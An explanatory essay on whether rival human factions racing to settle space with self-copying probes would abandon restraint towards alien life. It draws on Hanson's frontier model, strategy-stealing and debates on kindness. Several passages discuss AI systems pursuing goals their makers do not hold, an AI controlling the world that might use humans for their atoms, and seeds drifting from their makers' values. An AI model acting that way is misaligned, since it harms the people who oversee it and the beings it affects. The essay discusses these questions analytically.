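# Whether rival human factions racing to settle space would stop sparing alien life

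## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

Interstellar settlement is the spread of a civilisation from its home star to other stars. Nobody can do it yet, and nobody has confirmed life beyond Earth, but astronomers, economists and philosophers have written about both for decades, partly to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Some of that writing bears on how settlers would treat the life they found. Alien life here means microbes, complex organisms, or intelligent beings who cannot yet travel between stars. Many people would want settlers to leave such life alone, but that wish might have little influence if several human groups set out at once, each hoping to reach the best systems first.

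The worry is that a race between factions to settle space would erode restraint, and that alien life would die even though most of humanity wanted to spare it. A faction here is any human group that runs its own settlement effort, such as a state, company or movement. Restraint means leaving alien life and what it needs to live untouched, even when a faction would gain from taking them.

### Why the first to arrive keeps the system

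No ship or signal can travel faster than light, and even the nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away. In *Space races*, a report on how fast a mature civilisation could settle the universe, Anders Sandberg (2018) considers a trip of 200 light years, which takes about 240 years at 83% of the speed of light. If the settlers break a rule on arrival, news of it takes 200 years to reach home, and a ship sent immediately in response takes another 240, so any punishment comes about 440 years after the offence. Sandberg concludes that coordination can't be enforced over large distances.

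Self-copying craft called seeds, rather than crews in starships, would probably settle space, and most models use them. A seed lands in a star system, turns local material into mines, factories and generators, and launches seeds of its own once it has enough of this equipment. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, guesses that a seed might be anything "between a grain of pollen and a battleship" in size. It might carry a single mind or the information for making trillions of them, and people could follow later as transmitted signals. Seeds fail more often the farther and faster they fly, so Hanson supposes that the quickest way to cover a very long distance is to stop often and build new ones. Each new system is then valuable both in itself and as a base for reaching the next. The frontier is the outermost edge of the settled region, where unclaimed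 systems are still available.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumes that nobody could enforce a claim to an unreached system, least of all against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, so it goes to whoever arrives first. The title is his phrase for using up the resources of space in the race to claim more of them. In the 2008 chapter, he supposes that even a moderately developed system can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion because a holder about to be defeated can destroy the resources, which leaves the invader with a net loss. Conflict in which holding a system takes far fewer resources than attacking it is called defence-dominant.

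If both assumptions hold, a few years' lead decides who keeps a star system for good, which is why so many writers expect a race. Neither assumption has been established, though. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might need few resources to wreck a system, even where nobody could capture it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) says in his talk *Can goodness compete?* that people keep telling him with great confidence that space warfare favours the defender, but he doesn't take it for granted.

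### What obedient machines would settle

A seed 200 light years out cannot wait four centuries for an answer from home, so something on board has to make decisions, and that is usually assumed to be an AI. People often fear that an AI would pursue goals that none of its makers hold. Even if engineers solved that problem completely, rival human factions could still be racing to settle space.

The relevant definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment". An intent-aligned AI can still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the person wanted. He also separates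 the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right.

The outcome then depends on who H is, and with several factions there are several Hs. Suppose one faction wants to leave a planet's microbes alone, another wants to mine the planet's metal, and each has an AI that serves it faithfully. If the mining faction arrives first, its AI strips the planet without any malfunction. The other faction's AI would work out what its operators lose by keeping their rule about microbes, and might well ask whether they still want it.

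In the same talk, Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a guard to protect a child, the parent supplies the values and the guard supplies the labour. Intent-aligned AI would let human values direct extremely capable labour, but it would not remove a competitive disadvantage that comes from the values themselves. A moral rule against a profitable move creates such a disadvantage whenever rivals are willing to make that move.

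One reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's methods and so have no built-in disadvantage. Carlsmith takes the term from an essay by Christiano and illustrates it with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing against an agent that wants only paperclips. The two can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they finally make. Restraint does not fit this picture well, because it limits what a faction does while gathering resources. A faction that spares living planets cannot copy a rival that dismantles them.

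### How much kindness is enough

A 2023 exchange between Nate Soares and Christiano raised the question of what powerful agents would do with weak ones they had no need to harm. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a post that broad concern for other beings is a human inheritance that AI systems would not acquire automatically. In the comments, Christiano objected to the further suggestion that an AI in control of the world would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

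Christiano proposed measuring an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He thought humanity would collectively give much more than a millionth. He also thought a far smaller share would be enough to spare a weak species that asks only to be left where it is, when the strong species has a universe to use. In his example, a weaker species debates whether approaching humans will murder them all, and one member hopes the humans might leave them a trillionth of the universe's resources. He thought selection against such small amounts of kindness would be close to negligible.

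Soares doubted that humans are even one-millionth kind, in the relevant sense. He wrote that he might pay five dollars for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same five dollars could buy an outcome for the fish that he valued more. He guessed that people would try to teach young alien civilisations friendship rather than grant their wishes or leave them alone. By the definition above, that is also a failure of restraint, though a milder one than mining their planet.

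Carlsmith's essay on being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips) offers a reason to expect more of people. He understands niceness as giving some direct weight to what others want, so the fact that aliens do not want to die counts in itself against killing them. He finds it plausible that someone who woke up in a society of peaceful aliens who cared only about making paperclips should mostly leave them alone. This reasoning does not cover microbes, which have no preferences, so a person who wants them spared needs another reason, perhaps the value of a second, independent line of life, or what biologists could learn from it.

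The exchange was mostly about AI and humans, and Christiano explicitly limited his claim to amounts of kindness large enough for a trivial effort but too small for a big sacrifice. He also conceded that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its makers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability. For a civilisation with no rivals, sparing one inhabited planet among billions of stars would be a trivial effort. Competition may turn it into a big sacrifice, since a faction that spared the planet could lose its place in the race.

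### The argument in steps

1. Several factions send out seeds, and no authority can command all of them.
2. An unclaimed system goes to the first seed to arrive.
3. Sparing alien life costs a faction speed, resources or both.
4. A faction that keeps paying this cost ends up with less than its rivals, and a faction that wants to keep up must stop paying it.
5. So the least restrained settlers decide what happens to alien life, however many people want it left alone.
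6. Only an agreement that binds every faction can change this.

Step 1 assumes there is no singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Hanson's 2008 chapter describes the extreme case, in which a strong central government keeps every colonist to nearly the same personality for a million years. If that personality prefers to go slowly, colonisation goes slowly. Step 1 also assumes that the factions leave at roughly the same time. A faction with a thousand-year head start could treat life in its own neighbourhood however it liked, at least until another faction caught up.

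What a faction gives up in step 3 by sparing alien life could be tiny or very large, depending on how common life is and how much of a system counts as what that life needs. Microbes under the ice of a single moon might need only the moon and its planet, leaving the asteroids free for mining, whereas a civilisation on a planet's surface also needs sunlight. Carlsmith's essay raises the same difficulty when he asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and he does not claim that the question is settled. If a faction gave up nothing by sparing alien life, the argument would stop here, because a faction with any concern for that life would spare it.

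The step from 4 to 5 needs the most scrutiny, because restrained settlers could end up with less territory without losing all of it. A restrained faction that holds a third of the settled systems still decides what happens in that third, and alien life there survives. The least restrained settlers would decide everywhere only if something removed restrained settlers from the race, changed their minds, or let rivals into the systems they spared.

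Step 6 does not distinguish between two kinds of rival that Carlsmith separates. If every faction would like to spare alien life and breaks its rule only because it expects the others to break theirs, all of them gain from an agreement, and the difficulty is making promises that each side can believe. A pure expander (often called a "locust" in the literature) values growth for its own sake, so it gains nothing from agreeing to slow down. An agreement that binds every faction would have to restrain such a group by force or keep it from launching.

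### Selection, pressure and pre-emption

Suppose one faction, the Keepers, has a rule of leaving living worlds alone, and another, the Takers, has no such rule. There are three ways restraint can disappear from the region they settle, and two of them don't require the Keepers to change their behavior.

Selection happens when restrained settlers leave fewer successors. The Keepers pass over some good systems or take longer to use them, so each of their settlements sends out slightly fewer seeds, or later ones. With each generation, the Takers' descendants hold more of the frontier. Hanson makes the general point in *The Great Filter*, writing that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". In the 2008 chapter he asks whether our descendants will isolate planets of primitive life to study their evolution. He answers that some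 settled descendants might, but that those near the frontier, after a very long race, would have few resources to spare for luxuries.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes a popular view, which he credits to Jared Diamond, that farmers displaced hunter-gatherers over most of the Earth because farming yields more calories from the same land. Farming communities therefore grew faster and could outfight their neighbours, even though farming was in various ways a worse life. This could happen without anyone choosing the result or persuading hunter-gatherers to farm. This kind of selection requires settlers who resemble their ancestors, real differences between lineages, and enough generations for small disadvantages to add up.

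Under pressure, the Keepers see the Takers pulling ahead, or merely expect them to, and drop their own rule for fear of losing. This can happen before the first launch. In a mailing-list exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer, Hanson (1998) wrote that regions "should still fear falling too far behind" the regions that compete with them. Dai asked whether that would matter only at the borders, leaving the interior of each region relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said that someone would have to work out a model to see. Because pressure depends on expectations, the Keepers might abandon their rule even if the Takers had secretly adopted it and both factions would otherwise have kept it.

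In pre-emption, a rival takes what the Keepers spared. Suppose a Keeper seed reaches a star with a living planet, leaves the whole system alone and flies on. Thirty years later, a Taker seed lands on the planet and starts taking it apart. The planet is lost even if the Keepers are as numerous and committed to their rule as ever. One unrestrained faction within reach is enough for this to happen, even in the first generation. The Keepers could instead settle a lifeless moon in the same system and guard the planet, which would give them the defender's advantage, if there is one. But they would have to put resources into a garrison while the Takers put theirs into seeds.

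## Why would an unregulated settlement race reward speed?

Guarding a planet makes the Keepers lose their place in the race only if the settlers who put the most into speed win. Hanson's 1998 paper is the main attempt to show that they do. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, and he thought earlier writers had mostly relied on intuition about how advanced societies behave. Some expected life to fill every niche it could reach. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman expected only peaceful societies to last long enough to settle much of the galaxy. Hanson wanted a prediction that didn't depend on guesses about the settlers' character. He argued that if settlers differ and only the fastest can stay at the frontier, the frontier will eventually hold only the fastest, whatever the first settlers were like.

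### What Hanson assumes

The paper has five main assumptions.

1. Settlers hold varied values, or their values change over the generations.
2. Colonies are independent enough to act on their own values.
3. Nobody enforces property rights in a system that no one has reached.
4. The first seed to land in a system gets it, and defence costs much the same everywhere.
5. Technology no longer changes, because settlers already know the laws of physics and have explored most possible designs.

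The race must also have gone on for a long time and moved far from where it began. It matters for alien life that a seed commits to a single system at some point in its flight and is too weak to try another if it fails to settle there.

### What sets the speed of the frontier

The central quantity is G, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey to the next stop:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) · A(bx))

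- x is the distance a seed flies and v is its speed, so x/v is the flight time.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, so T − x/v is the time a colony spends building before it launches.
- R is what the colony has gathered in that time, minus the cost of its launching equipment.
- h is hardness, meaning how well a seed withstands dust and radiation.
- C is the cost of launching one more seed, which depends on its speed and hardness.
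- b sets the rate at which seeds perish in flight, and also depends on speed and hardness.
- A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight.

Dividing R by C gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing again by A gives the number that survive.

Hanson's frontier condition selects the highest average speed, x/T, for which G is at least 1, counting years on the ground as well as in flight. Suppose colonies at the outermost edge each had two surviving successors. A lineage could then pull ahead by launching a little earlier or flying a little farther, and even if this cut its successors to 1.5 per colony, it would still grow in number. Its descendants would become the new edge, and a still faster lineage could overtake them in the same way. This would stop only when any faster lineage would shrink.

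Hanson puts no numbers into these functions. Suppose, for illustration, that seeds fly at half the speed of light. A colony can launch one seed after 10 years, and the number grows with the cube of its age, so it can launch eight after 20 years. The number of survivors falls by a factor of 2.7 with every 10 light years of flight. Each colony sends its seeds as far as it can while still expecting one to survive.

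| Years spent building | Seeds launched | Light years flown | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.4 | 12 | 39 | 30.9% |
| 27 | 20 | 30 | 87 | 34.4% |
| 50 | 125 | 48 | 147 | 32.9% |

Colonies that launch their seeds after 27 years win the race. Those that launch after 15 years have too few seeds to risk a long flight, and those that wait 50 years lose more time than their extra seeds are worth. Of the 20 seeds each winning colony launches, 19 die on the way. Hanson's first result is that, at a stable frontier, only one seed from each colony survives to found another, however many the colony launches.

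The race therefore rewards a high average speed, but not necessarily an early launch. Hanson shows that if the risk of death per light year is constant, frontier colonies launch only after their local growth has begun to slow. He adds that if the first settlers behave the same way, they will not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has sped up over history, starts to slow.

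Making seeds harder also greatly reduces the number needed. If the risk per light year is again constant, halving the death rate reduces that number to its square root. A trillion plain seeds therefore do the same job as a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, one in a million with half the death rate will, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each harder seed. Settlers facing these odds have few resources to spare for anything except better seeds.

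Small variations in launch times and flight speeds push some lineages behind the frontier, into regions where others have already occupied some of the systems. Later generations are more numerous, but on average they fall further behind, and they stay longer at each stop. If they keep their ancestors' values, they try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations where they are. Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind the frontier, so the regions it has crossed should be quiet.

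Some systems never get a colony, because as empty systems become rare, fewer seeds find one and launching more stops being worthwhile. Settlers also leave once a colony's growth falls below a minimum rate. In the invented example, that rate is about 11% a year, which a colony reaches after 27 years.

### A one per cent handicap

At the frontier G is exactly 1, so a lineage that spends anything on other purposes has fewer successors. Suppose a lineage diverts 1% of its resources to sparing or guarding living worlds while keeping the same speed as its rivals. G falls to 0.99, and the loss compounds. After 100 generations the lineage has about 37% (0.99^100) of the numbers it would otherwise have had, and after 1,000 generations about 0.004%.

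A restrained lineage could suffer the same loss without giving up any materials. If one target system in a hundred turned out on arrival to hold life and the seed sent there did not settle, that seed would be lost because it could not fly on. To avoid this, the lineage would have to detect life from a great distance or find something else in the system that it was willing to use.

These figures are averages over many colonies, and the fate of any single lineage depends on luck. If each colony leaves one surviving successor on average, a lineage that starts from one colony launching 20 seeds has about a 2% chance of still being at the frontier after 100 generations. A 1% difference between two factions would therefore show up reliably only if each had many colonies at the frontier.

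The handicapped lineage could slow down instead of shrinking. In the invented example, each of its colonies would need only about one more month of building to make up for the missing 1%. The lineage would keep its full numbers and advance about 0.1% more slowly. After 100 generations it would be nine years behind its rivals. After 1,000 generations, a journey of 30,000 light years, it would be about 90 years behind.

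The harm from a 90-year delay depends on how quickly settlers fill in the space behind the leading edge. The first colonies at the edge are so sparse that almost every system there is still empty, so a lineage 90 years behind would still find some unclaimed. But if its rivals had already taken the best ones, it would have to settle systems that support slower growth, and would fall behind faster. The penalty looks mild in the invented figures because they assume colonies can double their resources in a few years. With slower growth, the extra building time would be longer.

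### What the model means for living worlds

Hanson's paper contains almost nothing about inhabited systems, except that it offers ours as a possible example of one that an earlier wave of settlers ignored. But his results matter for alien life because, when systems differ in quality, seeds at the leading edge go only to the best type. If some systems in the invented example took twice as long to yield the same resources, a lineage that settled in them would advance at 26% of light speed, compared with 34% for one that skipped them. The fastest settlers would pass over the poor systems, and any life there might survive.

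Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Afterwards, he writes, "the rare untouched sapling would find itself in a large quiet region". This protection depends on whether living worlds happen to be in systems where growth is slow, not on anyone's wish to spare life. The model doesn't link life to slow growth. Hanson's examples of good resources are plenty of starlight and asteroids with a useful mix of elements, and a system could have both and a living planet.

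Life in rich systems would have no such protection. Colonies use the best materials first and move on to poorer ones as these run out, so a living planet might last a while if it were awkward to mine. Under Hanson's assumptions, nearly all of a colony's seeds leave at the same time, possibly before the colony has started mining the planet. But he also describes colonists who stay behind after the main launch. They would be short of good materials and might then mine the planet.

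The neglect of poor systems may not last, either. Hanson accepts that a slower wave could follow the first and use the systems it skipped because they grew too slowly. If both waves start from the same place and the second travels at 79% of the first one's speed, it has covered about half as much space at any given moment. In the invented example, settlers using the poor systems would move at 76% of the leaders' speed and would have reached 44% of the volume the leaders had. In a single galaxy they would eventually reach the rest, because the leaders would run out of room at its edge.

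In March 1998 a correspondent suggested to Hanson that "squatters" would follow the pioneers. Hanson called this plausible but said he had not modelled it. By September, in *The Great Filter*, he expected some of our descendants to use almost all the matter and energy they could economically reach, even in "backwater" solar systems like ours. If he is right, the worlds that the first settlers ignore would be spared only temporarily. The delay might still be valuable, since in a few thousand years an owner with different values could take over the system.

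### Which assumptions are doubtful

Hanson's model is theoretical, and no one can observe the process it describes. Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list message, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper. The mathematics describes the state a race settles into once no one can do better by changing strategy, but does not establish how long that takes. Sandberg notes that the evolutionary pressure comes from short hops, which produce many generations. Long flights directly to distant galaxies would produce only a few.

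Accurate copying could keep values from varying as seeds spread. A seed could carry its instructions as digital files with error-correcting codes, and its makers could design it to keep their principles. The programmer Hal Finney made this point to Hanson in 2000, asking whether whoever launched the first wave could "lock in" principles in its daughter colonies. Hanson agreed that a single colonising agency might assign rights to places and take its time, but he worried about others who set out separately and got in front. He compared the settlers to firms trying to keep prices high, each of which gains from secretly undercutting the rest, and denied that compassion or foresight would solve the problem. So accurate copying helps only if every faction starts with the same principles, and rival factions already differ in their values at the first launch.

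An older argument holds that selection works against aggression. Hanson quotes Sagan and Newman's view that aggressive societies destroy themselves once their weapons are powerful enough, so those left to settle the galaxy have learned mutual respect. For this to protect alien life, the filter would have to act on every faction before departure and select for respect towards microbes as well as towards armed rivals. Sagan and Newman did apply it, with "very high precision", to every state and individual within a civilisation, but that is a demanding assumption. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson expects expansion even when most people want to leave the universe in its natural state, provided that their society is competitive enough to let the others act on their own views.

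Hanson admitted to Dai in March 1998 that he liked assuming settlers cannot enforce property rights partly because it lets a theorist predict behaviour from selection alone. If settlers can enforce those rights, the outcome depends on what they want, which he did not know how to predict. That would be good for alien life, because the wishes of people who want to spare it would again affect the outcome.

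Still, Hanson had a reason to think enforcement would fail. He called settlers who slip ahead of an agreed schedule "sooners", after the people who entered Oklahoma before its land was officially opened. Law-abiding settlers could catch them only by exceeding their own highest sustainable speed. Above that speed, G is below 1, so the pursuing force shrinks with every generation, and the resources needed to catch the sooners rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested treating all descendants of violators as outlaws, but Hanson answered that sooners who stayed ahead might not care. An agreement made at home, which Hanson (2008) considers, would have to deal with this problem before anyone left.

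### Dai's question about borders

In the same conversation, Dai asked whether the pressure would act only at the borders. He expected each region to concentrate its resources there, and he thought untouched interiors might explain why nobody has observed a colonisation wave. Hanson replied that his own paper offered another explanation, that a wave may have passed by here without staying.

Hanson said the question needed a model, and part of that model is geometry. If a restrained faction's frontier is a long straight line moving outwards, a slightly faster rival beside it can send seeds diagonally into the empty space ahead of the line. If the restrained faction is 0.1% slower, as in the invented example, the border between them moves sideways into its territory by about 4.6 light years for every 100 light years the frontier advances. Over 30,000 light years, the restrained faction would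 lose a strip about 1,400 light years wide on each side that faces a rival.

A faction whose frontier was 10,000 light years wide would keep most of it. If it were 1% slower instead, it would lose about 4,200 light years on each side and keep only a narrow strip. The pressure starts at the borders, as Dai supposed, but the borders move, and how much of the interior they reach depends on the speed difference and the width of the territory. This assumes that the restrained faction keeps every system behind its frontier, including those it leaves unoccupied, but an unoccupied system with a living planet might attract a trespasser even deep inside its territory.

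### How much speed can resources buy?

In Hanson's model, a faction can always use more resources to improve its chance of arriving first, by building harder or more numerous seeds. Sandberg describes limits that could weaken this link. Because a seed has to stop when it arrives, even one with a perfect engine needs a launch mass 3.7 times its payload to fly at 87% of light speed, and 19.9 times to fly at 99.5%. Including the energy to launch the extra mass, the faster seed takes about 48 times as much energy and arrives only 15 years sooner on a flight of 100 light years. Interstellar gas also strikes the seed, delivering about 150 kilowatts per square metre at 94% of light speed, far more than strong sunlight on Earth.

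Sandberg argues that once every faction's seeds fly at the practical speed limit, no faction has a speed advantage, and launching becomes a gamble on arriving a little earlier or on rivals' seeds failing. He thinks this might lead factions to launch seeds that would probably fail. It would not obviously make them mine more planets, since extra metal cannot push a seed past the limit, but they could use the metal to build more seeds and so make more attempts.

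Improving technology also complicates the race, because a later, faster seed can overtake an earlier one. Over a billion light years, a gain in speed of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. Sandberg concludes that a faction with more resources would do best to wait until technology stopped improving. A weaker faction has a reason to leave early and secretly, because it would lose an open race later. Such departures are a problem for any restraint agreement that the stronger factions negotiate while they wait.

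The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* argues that the race would be far more wasteful. Its seeds gather fuel and copy themselves in flight, and they carry societies whose researchers keep finding ways to go faster. Since the first to pass gets the fuel, competition between the seeds would burn a large share, and perhaps most, of the resources within reach. A commenter objected that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes enormous extra energy and gains very little distance. A flight of 100,000 light years would end only about 900 years sooner. The idea's author replied that stops for fuel could be rare enough to keep the average speed above 90% of light speed. The post contains no calculation that settles the disagreement.

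Hanson's paper doesn't settle it either. Despite its title, it doesn't estimate the share of resources that the race would burn, and its abstract describes regions with "vast unused resources". A star releases its energy over billions of years, so a race lasting thousands of years could use only a tiny part of it, unless settlers could convert matter into energy quickly.

The outcome would be different if more spending always won a larger share. Economists often model a contest by setting each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. In this model, two equal rivals competing for a system each spend a quarter of its value, or half in total, and ten rivals together spend nine tenths. The model applies to a settlement race only if extra spending, on escorts for example, can still win a system when faster seeds no longer can.

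Alien life could fare badly even in a race that left most resources unused. Living planets make up a tiny fraction of the matter in a galaxy, so settlers could consume all of them and still leave nearly all the starlight untouched. Whether these planets survive depends more on whether they hold the materials that settlers can turn into new seeds fastest than on how much of the galaxy's resources the race uses.

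## What would sparing alien life cost a faction in the race?

In Hanson's model, a faction that spares alien life falls behind only if sparing it uses up something the faction would otherwise have used to go faster. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that most good aims take almost nothing away from expansion, because settlers can postpone them. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also fly at close to top speed until they reach the most distant systems available to them, and then start filling systems with happy people.

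In the meantime, they only have to carry the instruction to do so. A seed that can build others in an unfamiliar system already needs an AI to run it, star charts and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that directives about welfare would add about a billionth to this, and that data storage might itself be a small part of a seed's mass. He therefore estimated that the directives would slow a seed by perhaps one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the chance differences caused by collisions or uneven gaps between stars.

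Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to join in the wasteful parts of the race, such as taking apart solar systems for fuel, as long as the extra speed increased the resources they would end up with. They would stop sooner than the Locusts, because there is no reason to burn the last systems once there is nowhere left to expand. One commenter accepted this for a group patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else first, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that programming self-control into a seed is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The plan also relies on accurate copying and on a finite number of reachable galaxies.

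### What can a faction copy?

Shulman's argument is a special case of the strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano (2019) set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* for a contest between humans and AI systems with bad aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use however they like.

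The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra piece on the board never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then ignore it and follow the same method as if playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such method exists. The proof requires both players to have the same moves available, but a faction that spares living planets gives up some of the moves its rivals have.

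In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai pointed out a second difficulty, which was that people were using the phrase for two different claims. The first was that copying a rival wins as much influence as the rival has, and the second was that this much influence is enough for a good outcome. For the Eudaimonians, the second claim follows from the first, since equal territory lets them create an equal amount of happiness. It doesn't follow for alien life, because a restrained faction that copied an unrestrained rival in every detail could finish with half the galaxy and no living planets in it apart from our own.

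In the same exchange, Christiano thought that people who care less about the long term might give their rivals a one-time advantage without changing the contest that followed. A rule to spare living worlds is different, because it might put the faction at a disadvantage at every stop. Dai was not convinced that we should expect factions to copy a rival's strategy by default, even for ordinary aims. An AI that respects its operators' mistakes may do worse than one that pursues its own aims competently, and people can't copy a strategy they don't understand.

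In the online discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, one participant defends the strategy-stealing assumption for people who care mostly about resources in the distant future. The participant argues that if engineers had completely solved alignment, the contest would be close to "unit-sum" for such people, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They allow a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached.

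Living planets are another, much less dramatic exception. When the Takers dismantle one, they gain a little metal and the Keepers lose something no amount of metal would replace. That difference is bad for the Keepers while the race lasts, but it also means the Takers might give up the planet for a small payment.

### Why restraint can't wait

A faction can put off pursuing happiness because the matter it needs will still be there later, but any alien life it destroys in the meantime will be gone. A rule to spare that life therefore has to apply during the race, when resources are most valuable to the competitors. A faction that leaves a living planet alone can still change its mind in a million years.

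A faction might try to get around this by having its seeds sample a planet's organisms, store their genetic sequences, mine the planet and rebuild the organisms elsewhere after the race. The extra data would slow a seed about as little as Shulman's welfare directives. This would preserve part of what a biologist wants from a second kind of life, but it would do nothing for the individuals that died. It would also lose whatever the samples missed, including nearly everything about how the parts of the biosphere fitted together. If the organisms were intelligent, the faction would be killing a people and promising to create more of them later.

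Carlsmith lists moral constraints among the ways strategy-stealing can fail, since an agent that wants paperclips may be willing to lie and steal when a good agent isn't. He also lists strategies that are harmful in themselves, the need to protect something fragile, and agents who win because they never stop to ask whether what they are doing is wrong. Restraint towards alien life involves all of these. When a questioner suggested that such failures might hurt bad agents too, Carlsmith agreed that a rival with its own constraints would have no advantage there. He admitted that he was choosing the rival to make his point, which he called "a little cheat-sy". A real contest might never include a rival whose values let it exploit this weakness.

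How much a faction loses by sparing alien life also depends on which of Carlsmith's two kinds of rival it faces. Some rivals would rather not race at all, and he compares a race among them to an arms race in which everybody would prefer smaller arsenals. If all the factions in such a race spared living planets, none would lose its place, so each would lose almost nothing. A faction facing a pure expander would still lose something. Carlsmith imagines a pure expander arriving in a new galaxy and burning all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an agent that wanted paperclips would find this absurd and agree to stop.

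### Could competition preserve kindness?

All this assumes that competition works against good values. Beren Millidge disputed that in a December 2025 keynote at a San Diego workshop about the world after human-level AI. He was responding to the fear that AI systems able to copy themselves quickly would compete until only resource maximisers were left.

Millidge's first example was plankton. They compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet the ocean contains many species and no single one has taken over. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge argued similarly that affection, curiosity and anger at cheats evolved in people under harsh competition, because groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who don't. He therefore thinks competing AI systems might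 develop values we would recognise.

His conditions were that the parties have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, repeated dealings, a memory of who cheated, and a way to communicate. Their ability to calculate must also be limited, because an agent that could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit it would have no use for a general rule against betrayal.

Factions at home might meet most of these conditions with one another, but not with alien life. Microbes cannot trade or take revenge, so settlers would gain nothing by cooperating with them, and intelligent beings who have not left their planet are far weaker than the settlers. A commenter made much the same point by asking how humans have treated the other species on Earth. Millidge accepted that cooperation could be common without including humans, and that it need not lead to values we think good. Another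 commenter distinguished valuing a friend from cooperating for one's own benefit, which stops when the benefit does.

Distance weakens the argument further. Millidge said that a seed sent to a galaxy billions of light years away could exchange only a few thoughts with its makers and might drift from their values. He thought an AI that expected this might decide not to send it. But that would leave the launch to whoever worries least about drift, and worrying less about drift is another competitive advantage on Carlsmith's list.

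Sparing alien life may benefit a faction indirectly. Factions that have to deal with each other for centuries could treat a neighbour's behaviour towards helpless aliens as evidence of how it would treat them if they became helpless. This would give a faction a selfish reason to be restrained, at least where others were close enough to see.

### How common is alien life?

If living worlds are extremely rare, a faction would give up little by following almost any rule about them. Nobody knows how common they are, because Earth is the only known example.

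Life's early start on Earth, perhaps 400 million years after the planet became habitable, is only weak evidence that life starts easily. The "hard steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, assumes that intelligent life requires several steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however unlikely each one is. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so with six hard steps the average interval would be about 770 million years. Estimates of how long life took to appear range from 200 to 800 million years. The early start is therefore compatible with life being everywhere or almost nowhere.

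*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model to estimate how common civilisations are. It starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared strangely early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, and hard steps are much more likely to be completed on planets that last longer. Over 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless the number of steps is small and long-lived planets are mostly uninhabitable.

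Hanson and colleagues explain why humans appeared so early by proposing a deadline. Some civilisations are "grabby", meaning they expand quickly, visibly change the regions they take, and keep going until they meet one another. These civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds itself in empty space must have appeared early. Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three parameters from the history of life on Earth, the date at which humans appeared, and the absence of visible grabby regions in our sky. They conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

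The aliens that a faction might spare are among those that Hanson and colleagues call "quiet". Hanson and colleagues calculate that if more than about one quiet civilisation in 10,000 becomes an expanding one, we should not expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. At exactly one in 10,000, and with their count of about 100 million stars in an average galaxy, the territory of one expanding civilisation would contain at least a billion stars for each quiet civilisation. Most quiet civilisations would have died out or not yet arisen when the settlers arrived, so a faction would lose almost nothing by sparing the rest.

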